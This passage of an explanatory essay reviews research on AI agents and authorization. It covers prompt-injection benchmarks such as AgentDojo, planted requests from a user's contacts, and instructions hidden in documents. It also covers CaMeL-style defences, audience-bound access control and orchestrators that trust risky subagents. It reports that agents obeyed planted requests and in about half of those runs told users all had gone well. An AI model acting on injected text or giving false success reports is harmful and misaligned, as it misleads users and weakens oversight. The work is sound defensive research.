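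The newer models in the study had mixed results. In OpenClaw, across the study's 14 domains, 28.9% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 38.6% against GPT-5.2. In the phone company, however, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2, at 45.9%.

### Familiar attacks and plausible requests

Attacks may succeed less often because models have become better at judging who is entitled to what, or because developers have trained them on the published attacks. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, ran a small experiment that helps separate these explanations.

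They took ten tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark from 2024, in which an agent does errands for a user and has to read something that another person wrote. In that record they placed one of three texts:

- AgentDojo's own attack, which falsely claims to come from the user and asks for an extra action.
- A new instruction to do something outside the task, which makes no such claim.
- A plausible request to change the task itself, from someone involved in it. For example, a friend who is due a refund asks for it to go to a relative's account.

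Each of three recent models tried every task four times with each text, which makes 40 runs per cell.

| Runs in which the agent did what the text asked | Known attack | New instruction | Plausible request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

A developer who tested only the known attack would conclude that all three models were safe. The new instruction also failed every time with two of the models, so memorizing the known attack can't fully explain their resistance. Those two seem to have learned a more general distrust of text that asks for an action unrelated to the task. The friend's request is related to the task, so it doesn't trigger that distrust, and the models often did not consider whether the friend had any right to change the user's instructions.

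The main study was much larger and had similar results. Lia and Dipta gave 16 models 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, where they planted several kinds of problematic text, including unrelated instructions and requests from the user's real contacts. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent complied after reading each kind, for five of the models and on average across all 16.

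| Model | Unrelated instruction | Request from a contact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26% | 54% |
| Average of 16 models | 19.5% | 46.2% |

The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI have almost stopped obeying unrelated instructions, an improvement on Kimi K2.5, the model behind several failures in *Agents of Chaos*. Progress on requests from contacts is slower and less even. GPT-6 Astra complied with these in 20% of runs, well below the average, so the weakness can be reduced. That rate is still far too high for a shop.

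The models did not appear to weigh the requests much. When Lia and Dipta planted only the contact's request, agents carried it out in 45% of runs if it involved money or credentials and in 46% if it was harmless and easy to undo. They complied at similar rates for relatives, friends, and coworkers or managers. People who want models to weigh claims of identity hope that models will be more careful when the possible harm is greater.

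The experiment tests authority, not forged identity, because the contacts wrote under their own names. An agent that lets a genuine friend redirect a payment would presumably do the same for a stranger who had taken over the friend's account, but Lia and Dipta did not test this.

Lia and Dipta's set-up may also have made compliance more likely. The agents were told never to ask anyone for confirmation, whereas a real assistant could ask the user. In most of the scenarios, the user's instructions also told the agent to read recent messages before starting, which suggests that those messages matter. A human assistant might well make some of the same changes, but Lia and Dipta counted them as errors because another instruction told the agents to do only what the user had explicitly asked. Agents that could not finish the task as written could still stop and report why. In the runs with only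 the contact's request, agents that had read it did so in under 2% of cases. In about half, they did what the contact wanted and told the user that all had gone well.

### An experiment that would settle it

Despite their different designs, the five studies together show that models can tell a claim from a verified identity, but not consistently enough for a business to rely on. Some models drew the distinction correctly in every study. However, models often changed their decision when the wording changed but the facts did not, for example when a requester gave fluent technical answers or a summary dropped a warning. In KC-Bench, they often made the opposite mistake and proceeded as before even though the evidence of identity was plainly wrong.

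Whether that is still true of the best models is less certain.

| Study | What was false or missing | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* | Proof that the user was a developer | Qwen3.7-Plus, and unstated versions of ChatGPT and Claude |
| Hu | The warning that nobody had verified an approval | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Lyu and colleagues | A name that matched the account | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 |
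| Chen and colleagues | In the phone company case, a staff role | GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Lia and Dipta | The sender's authority to change the task | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |

Only Lia and Dipta are known to have tested models close to the current frontier, and the senders in their tests did not lie about who they were. None of the five studies establishes whether Fable or Astra would give a stranger Helen Marsh's order because he said he was Helen.

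An experiment could answer that directly. The researchers would build a simulated shop in which software writes the verified customer number into a part of the context that the requester cannot edit. The model would read every order through a service account and decide which ones to show. The researchers would then vary two things independently. The verified customer would be either the owner of the order or somebody else, and the person in the chat would either claim nothing or claim to be the owner. The right decision depends only on the verified number, so for people who are not the owner the measure is:

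influence of the claim = P(order shown | claims to be the owner) − P(order shown | claims nothing)

The result should be zero, but a model that showed every order to everyone, or nothing to anyone, would also score zero. The researchers would therefore have to report both rates, as well as how often real owners got their orders.

The people making false claims should be able to learn from each refusal, as in the test proposed for the third view. They should also be free to imitate the format in which the software writes the customer number. Their wording should be new, because published attacks mainly test whether a model has seen them before. Some conversations should pass through a summary or a memory before the model decides, because Hu found the largest losses in conversations that did.

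The experiment would also need thousands of attempts, because the failure rate could still be about 0.1% after 3,000 independent attempts with no wrongful disclosure. Running the same requests through a fixed rule that compares customer numbers would give a baseline.

A result near zero against such attackers would be strong evidence that a model can rely on a verified identity even when someone tries to persuade it not to, as the third view requires. This ability would not help a guest without a session, because the model would still have only her claim.

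## What outside checks leave open, and what they cost

In Design B, ordinary software compares the customer numbers, so the model does not need to tell a claimed identity from a verified one. The comparison can show that order 4417 belongs to the person who logged in, but not that she asked for what the assistant is about to do, or that everyone who will read the answer may see it. A customer who has lost her password cannot log in, so the software cannot make the comparison for her. People who want access decisions made outside the model have answers to these objections, but some make the assistant much less useful.

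### Permitted actions that nobody requested

Suppose again that Helen Marsh logs in and uploads her new lease, in which someone has hidden an instruction to change her delivery address. If the model follows the instruction, the order system has to permit the change, because Helen may want to make the same change tomorrow. The wanted and unwanted tool calls have the same subject, action, resource and circumstances, so no rule that uses only those four inputs can distinguish them.

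In his commentary for SC Media, Nik Kale proposes two repairs. In the first, the software around the model records which operation the user requested, signs the record and attaches it to every tool call, so that the tool can refuse any other operation. This works only if something turns Helen's sentence into a named operation before the model reads the lease. In the second, the agent can draft a sensitive change, but a separate tool carries it out after checking the session. Kale makes human approval optional here, which seems too weak. Planted text that can trigger the draft might also trigger the tool that completes it, and the draft would still pass a check that it is recent.

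Debenedetti and colleagues went further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They built CaMeL, a system that tracks where instructions and data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes it as two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code step by step. In the shop it would work like this:

1. A planning model reads Helen's request, but not the lease, and writes a short program.
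2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the lease and returns a value such as an address.
3. The interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and tags each value with its origin.
4. Before each call, the interpreter checks the tags against the shop's policy.

If Helen asks only for a summary of her lease, the program contains no call that changes an address, so the hidden instruction can spoil the summary but cannot add a step. If she asks the assistant to change her address to the one in the lease, the program must contain that call, and whoever altered the lease can choose the address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that separating the two models does not necessarily protect the data that planned actions use. The policy in step 4 could refuse any address that came from a document, but it would then also refuse Helen's genuine request.

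Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stops nearly all of that benchmark's attacks. Later tests found a larger drop in task completion. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with and without its policy checks.

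| CaMeL on banking tasks | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 runs |
| Policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 runs |

The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. With only 16 different tasks, each percentage is uncertain by more than 20 points. The attacks were also AgentDojo's standard ones, so the table may understate how much the checks would prevent if an attacker had studied the system.

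Garby and colleagues also found cases in which CaMeL lost track of a value's origin. They built their own agent, Randori, on an interpreter whose tracking they proved sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Randori's plan can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the tasks, and across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attempts. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing the trusted mark blocked the attack but also blocked legitimate tasks that depended on a file.

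Tracking origins cannot settle that last case, because the user did leave the decision to the document. The shop can still show Helen the new address on a screen the model does not control and ask her to confirm it. This takes her a few seconds and protects her as long as she reads what she is confirming.

### Filtering before the model reads

An assistant that only answers questions can also misuse permissions. Many assistants search a company's documents, put the most relevant passages in the context and write an answer from them. The developer can check the user's permissions during the search, after the search but before the passages reach the model, or after the model has written its answer.

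Checking the answer is the least reliable of these. In one test in *Contextual Candour* (2026), Qwen-2.5-14B had a leakage rate of 46.5% when its prompt contained the disclosure policy. Having the same model filter its own answers lowered the rate to 33.8%, and using the stronger GPT-5.1 as the filter lowered it to 10.4%. Training the original model for the task instead lowered it to 6.3%.

A filter can miss a secret that the answer doesn't state openly. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) describe an attack in which planted text leads an email assistant to disguise a confidential revenue figure as a proposed meeting date. A filter that looks for financial data finds none, and the employee who reviews the draft may approve it. They add that CaMeL's fixed plan would not stop this leak, because drafting a reply already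 includes searching the employee's files.

Dropping forbidden passages after the search but before the model reads them is safer, because a model cannot reveal a passage it never received, but the protection then depends entirely on that one filter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this approach the easiest to build and insufficient alone. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Namboothiri in which fetching first and checking afterwards still exposed unauthorized material in 86.1% of base queries. In another study it cites, permission checks inside the database reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The two studies tested different systems, so their figures do not measure the benefit of moving the checks into the database.

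This approach can help with the meeting note that Nadia Bell, the warehouse supervisor, needs. The shop can divide the note into passages, label the one about the driver's investigation as restricted to personnel staff, and let the search return the delivery figures. Someone still has to write and update the labels. A model could suggest labels in advance, when no employee is trying to talk it into releasing something, but its mistakes would affect every later search.

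### One channel, two readers

Correctly identifying the person asking is not enough to protect data if other people can read the reply. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, gives an example in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). A finance chief has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent uses her permissions, which cover salaries, so it may post salary data for everyone in the channel to see.

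Suppose Nadia shares a channel with Ines Holt, the shop's head of personnel.

| Document | Ines may read | Nadia may read | Assistant may use in their channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| March delivery figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver's disciplinary file | Yes | No | No |
| Warehouse alarm codes | No | Yes | No |

Ines asks why so many parcels went out late in March. An assistant that checked only her permissions could open the disciplinary file and post what it found in front of Nadia. The shop has to use the overlap of the two readers' permissions instead:

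documents available in the channel = documents Ines may read ∩ documents Nadia may read

In the earlier notation, D(s, read, r, c) must be "permit" for every person s who can read the channel. Ines can still ask about the driver in a private chat. In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, Kolhe (2026) recommends calculating the overlap before retrieval, so that the agent's credentials cannot open the forbidden file. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells this kind of software, but Bhatt and colleagues reach much the same rule, with one exception for when the owner of the information explicitly agrees to share it.

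Memory creates the same problem across conversations. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, has the software record who was present when the assistant learned each fact. The fact may enter a later context only if everyone now reading was in that original audience:

current readers ⊆ original audience

Something Ines said privately therefore stays out of the shared channel, but something said in the channel can come up in a private chat with either woman. If the software cannot determine who is reading, it admits only public facts into the context. No forbidden fact entered the context in any of Liu's 79 synthetic scenarios. That result follows from the rule, so it mainly shows that the code applied the rule correctly.

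The rule also withholds facts that everyone present already knows. If Ines and Nadia each tell the assistant separately that a courier has raised its prices, neither record has both women in its audience, so the assistant cannot mention the increase in their channel. Liu accepts this limitation because working out what people know in common would again require guesswork. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) treats the loss of facts that readers were entitled to see as the main thing to measure. The loss is likely to grow with the audience. In a channel of 200 people, one contractor with narrow permissions could limit the assistant to little more than public documents. The shop also has to decide whether people who join later may read old answers.

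### Rights that pass between agents

An assistant may hand parts of a job to other agents. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, by Krti Tallam of the software company Kamiwaza AI, describes an analyst who asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. An orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, sends one agent to fetch documents and another to combine them. The agent fetching documents has no access to a restricted memo about a possible liability. Even if every access check works correctly, the analyst can be misled if the summary looks complete without the memo. The system therefore has to pass along a record of what it left out, who asked, and what rights each agent received.

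Combining documents that an analyst is allowed to read can also reveal something the analyst is not allowed to know. Tallam considers this problem unsolved in general, though a business can forbid particular combinations and record which sources went into each answer.

Permissions may also change while the agents are working. Suppose an agent makes 10 calls a second with a token that lasts five minutes. If the business withdraws the agent's permission just after issuing the token, the agent could still make about 3,000 calls. Tallam cites work by Parakhin that limits the number of calls between checks instead of the time, so a faster agent can't make more calls before the next check. Checking at every access is safer than checking once at the start, but it can stop a job halfway.

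These faults can occur without an attacker. Tallam reports that software on one company's production platform was supposed to confine each session to a workspace. When it failed to do so, it gave the session wider access instead of ending it. Another component reported success even when it had failed to set the limit.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first read a database containing planted text, and both it and the orchestrator correctly treated the text as untrusted. The orchestrator then included the text in its request to a third agent, which treated everything from the orchestrator as trusted and followed the planted instruction. The researchers fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and outside data separately and keeps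 the tags on the data. They tested both the original setup and multi-CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

| Attacks that succeeded | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

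On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Much of the difficulty comes from having to write a program before seeing any data it will process, and stronger models handle this better. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without security policies, so task success could fall further for a business that added them.

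GPT-5.5 already resisted every attack in this test, so a business using it might reasonably ask whether an outside check would add enough protection to justify completing fewer tasks. But the benchmark's attacks are well known, and Lia and Dipta found that recent models that never obeyed AgentDojo's own attack often carried out a plausible request from someone involved in the task. A plan written before the agent reads any messages would stop it from following many such requests, unless the user had asked it to act on the messages.

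Surapani and colleagues find that several proposals agree on how to handle handoffs: keep a record of the whole chain, narrow the rights at each step and tie those rights to a particular task. They caution that this is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

### A true label on a risky agent

Verifying the agents themselves can make matters worse. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied orchestrators that choose among four subagents to do the work. In each task, one subagent had a risky private goal, such as following an attacker's instructions, while the other three served the user. The orchestrator saw labels that could describe each subagent's model, its capability tier or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family.

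With true family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks. When the researchers reversed the labels, the figure rose to 74.6%.

Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. One used software to verify that each subagent ran the stated model, another hid the labels, and the third required a fresh look at the evidence before each change. The table shows the average harm at the end of a task, on a scale from 0 to 100, for three frameworks.

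| Framework | No defence | Labels verified | Labels hidden | Evidence check before changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 21.6 |

Verifying the labels increased harm in all three frameworks, though the change in OpenClaw is too small to mean much. Mao and colleagues explain that verification left the label in place and made it more believable. But the danger came from the subagent's private goal, which can't be inferred from a model name, even a true one.

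The evidence against verification is limited. Another language model graded the outcomes, and some other measures improved; in Pi, for example, the orchestrator missed risks less often. The alternatives did not reliably reduce harm either. Hiding the labels slightly increased harm in two frameworks. In OpenCode, the evidence check raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

After verifying an identity, a system must still decide what that identity is allowed to do. The shop refuses Tom Reed order 4417 because it is certain that he is customer 3378. Minimax-M3 had no rule like the shop's and could take a verified name as a reason to trust a subagent with the work. Supporters of outside checks can reply that the verified identity should go to a policy engine, which looks up what that subagent may change. The policy engine would not detect the risky goal, but it could keep a subagent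 assigned to read files from deleting them.

### Customers who cannot log in

An outside check usually starts with a login, but account recovery exists for people who cannot log in. The Instagram takeovers happened at this point. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), written for US government services and widely used as a reference by companies, set out four main ways to recover an account:

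- The user enters a recovery code that she saved earlier.
- The service sends a code to an email address, phone number or postal address that it has already confirmed.
- The service sends a code to a trusted person whom the user named in advance.
- The user repeats the identity check that she passed when she enrolled, for example by showing official documents again.

Recovering an account that normally requires two factors generally takes more than a single code. The user can combine codes obtained in two different ways, use one code with a factor she still has, or repeat the identity check, but a name and postcode would not qualify. The service must also notify the account's owner of the recovery, which gives her a chance to object.

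All four methods depend on something the user did before she lost access. Suppose Helen has lost her phone and can't get into her old mailbox, and she never saved a code or named a trusted person. The shop has never seen her passport, so showing it now would prove that her name is Helen Marsh but not that she opened this account. Neither a model nor a clerk can create the missing evidence by asking better questions.

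A stricter check can lock out more honest customers than the number of attacks it prevents. Suppose 10,000 people ask a business to recover an account, and 100 of them are impostors. A weak check lets in 50 impostors and turns away 1% of the 9,900 honest people, or 99. A strict check stops every impostor but turns away 5% of the honest people, or 495. The strict check prevents 50 more takeovers but locks out 396 more customers, about eight for each takeover prevented. That may be worthwhile for a bank, but not for a shop where a customer can simply open a new account.

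A business can reduce this harm without accepting weaker proof for immediate access. It can warn every address on file and wait several days before completing a recovery, though this doesn't help a customer who needs her money today. It can also restore only part of the account at first, much as the shop limits what it tells a guest. Even a strict scheme can leave room for judgment. For people who lack the usual documents, NIST's guidelines describe trusted referees, who are trained staff that make decisions based on risk and follow written procedures.

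### Whether a model is worse than a help desk

People at help desks also give access to impostors. In July 2025, the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued the IT company Cognizant in a California court over a 2023 cyberattack. Clorox alleges that an attacker phoned the help desk Cognizant ran, posed as an employee, and got staff to reset passwords and multi-factor authentication without verifying who was calling. It claimed about $380 million in damages. Cognizant denied responsibility, saying that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had reasonably performed, and that Clorox's own security was poor.

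If the allegations are true, the help desk was design A with people in place of the model. Staff could reset an employee's credentials, and whether they did so depended on a conversation. A business that replaces such a desk with a model is replacing a system that was already insecure.

The lawsuit cannot show whether a model would have done better, because it concerns a few calls and gives no failure rate. A model can apply the same instruction at any hour, and the business can correct it everywhere at once. But an attacker can also try a model far more often than a clerk. Suppose a clerk wrongly accepts 5% of impostors and a model only 1%, and that each attempt is independent. Someone who phones the clerk 10 times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who opens 500 chats with the model has a chance of more than 99%. Limiting repeated attempts would help if the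 attacker cannot get around the limit by targeting a different account each time.

The same fix works for a human clerk and a language model. The reset tool should not run until other software has confirmed a code or another accepted proof, even if the clerk or the model has accepted the caller's claimed identity. Staff who handle exceptions should face the same restriction and need a second person's approval to override it, because an impostor whom the model turns away can phone them next.
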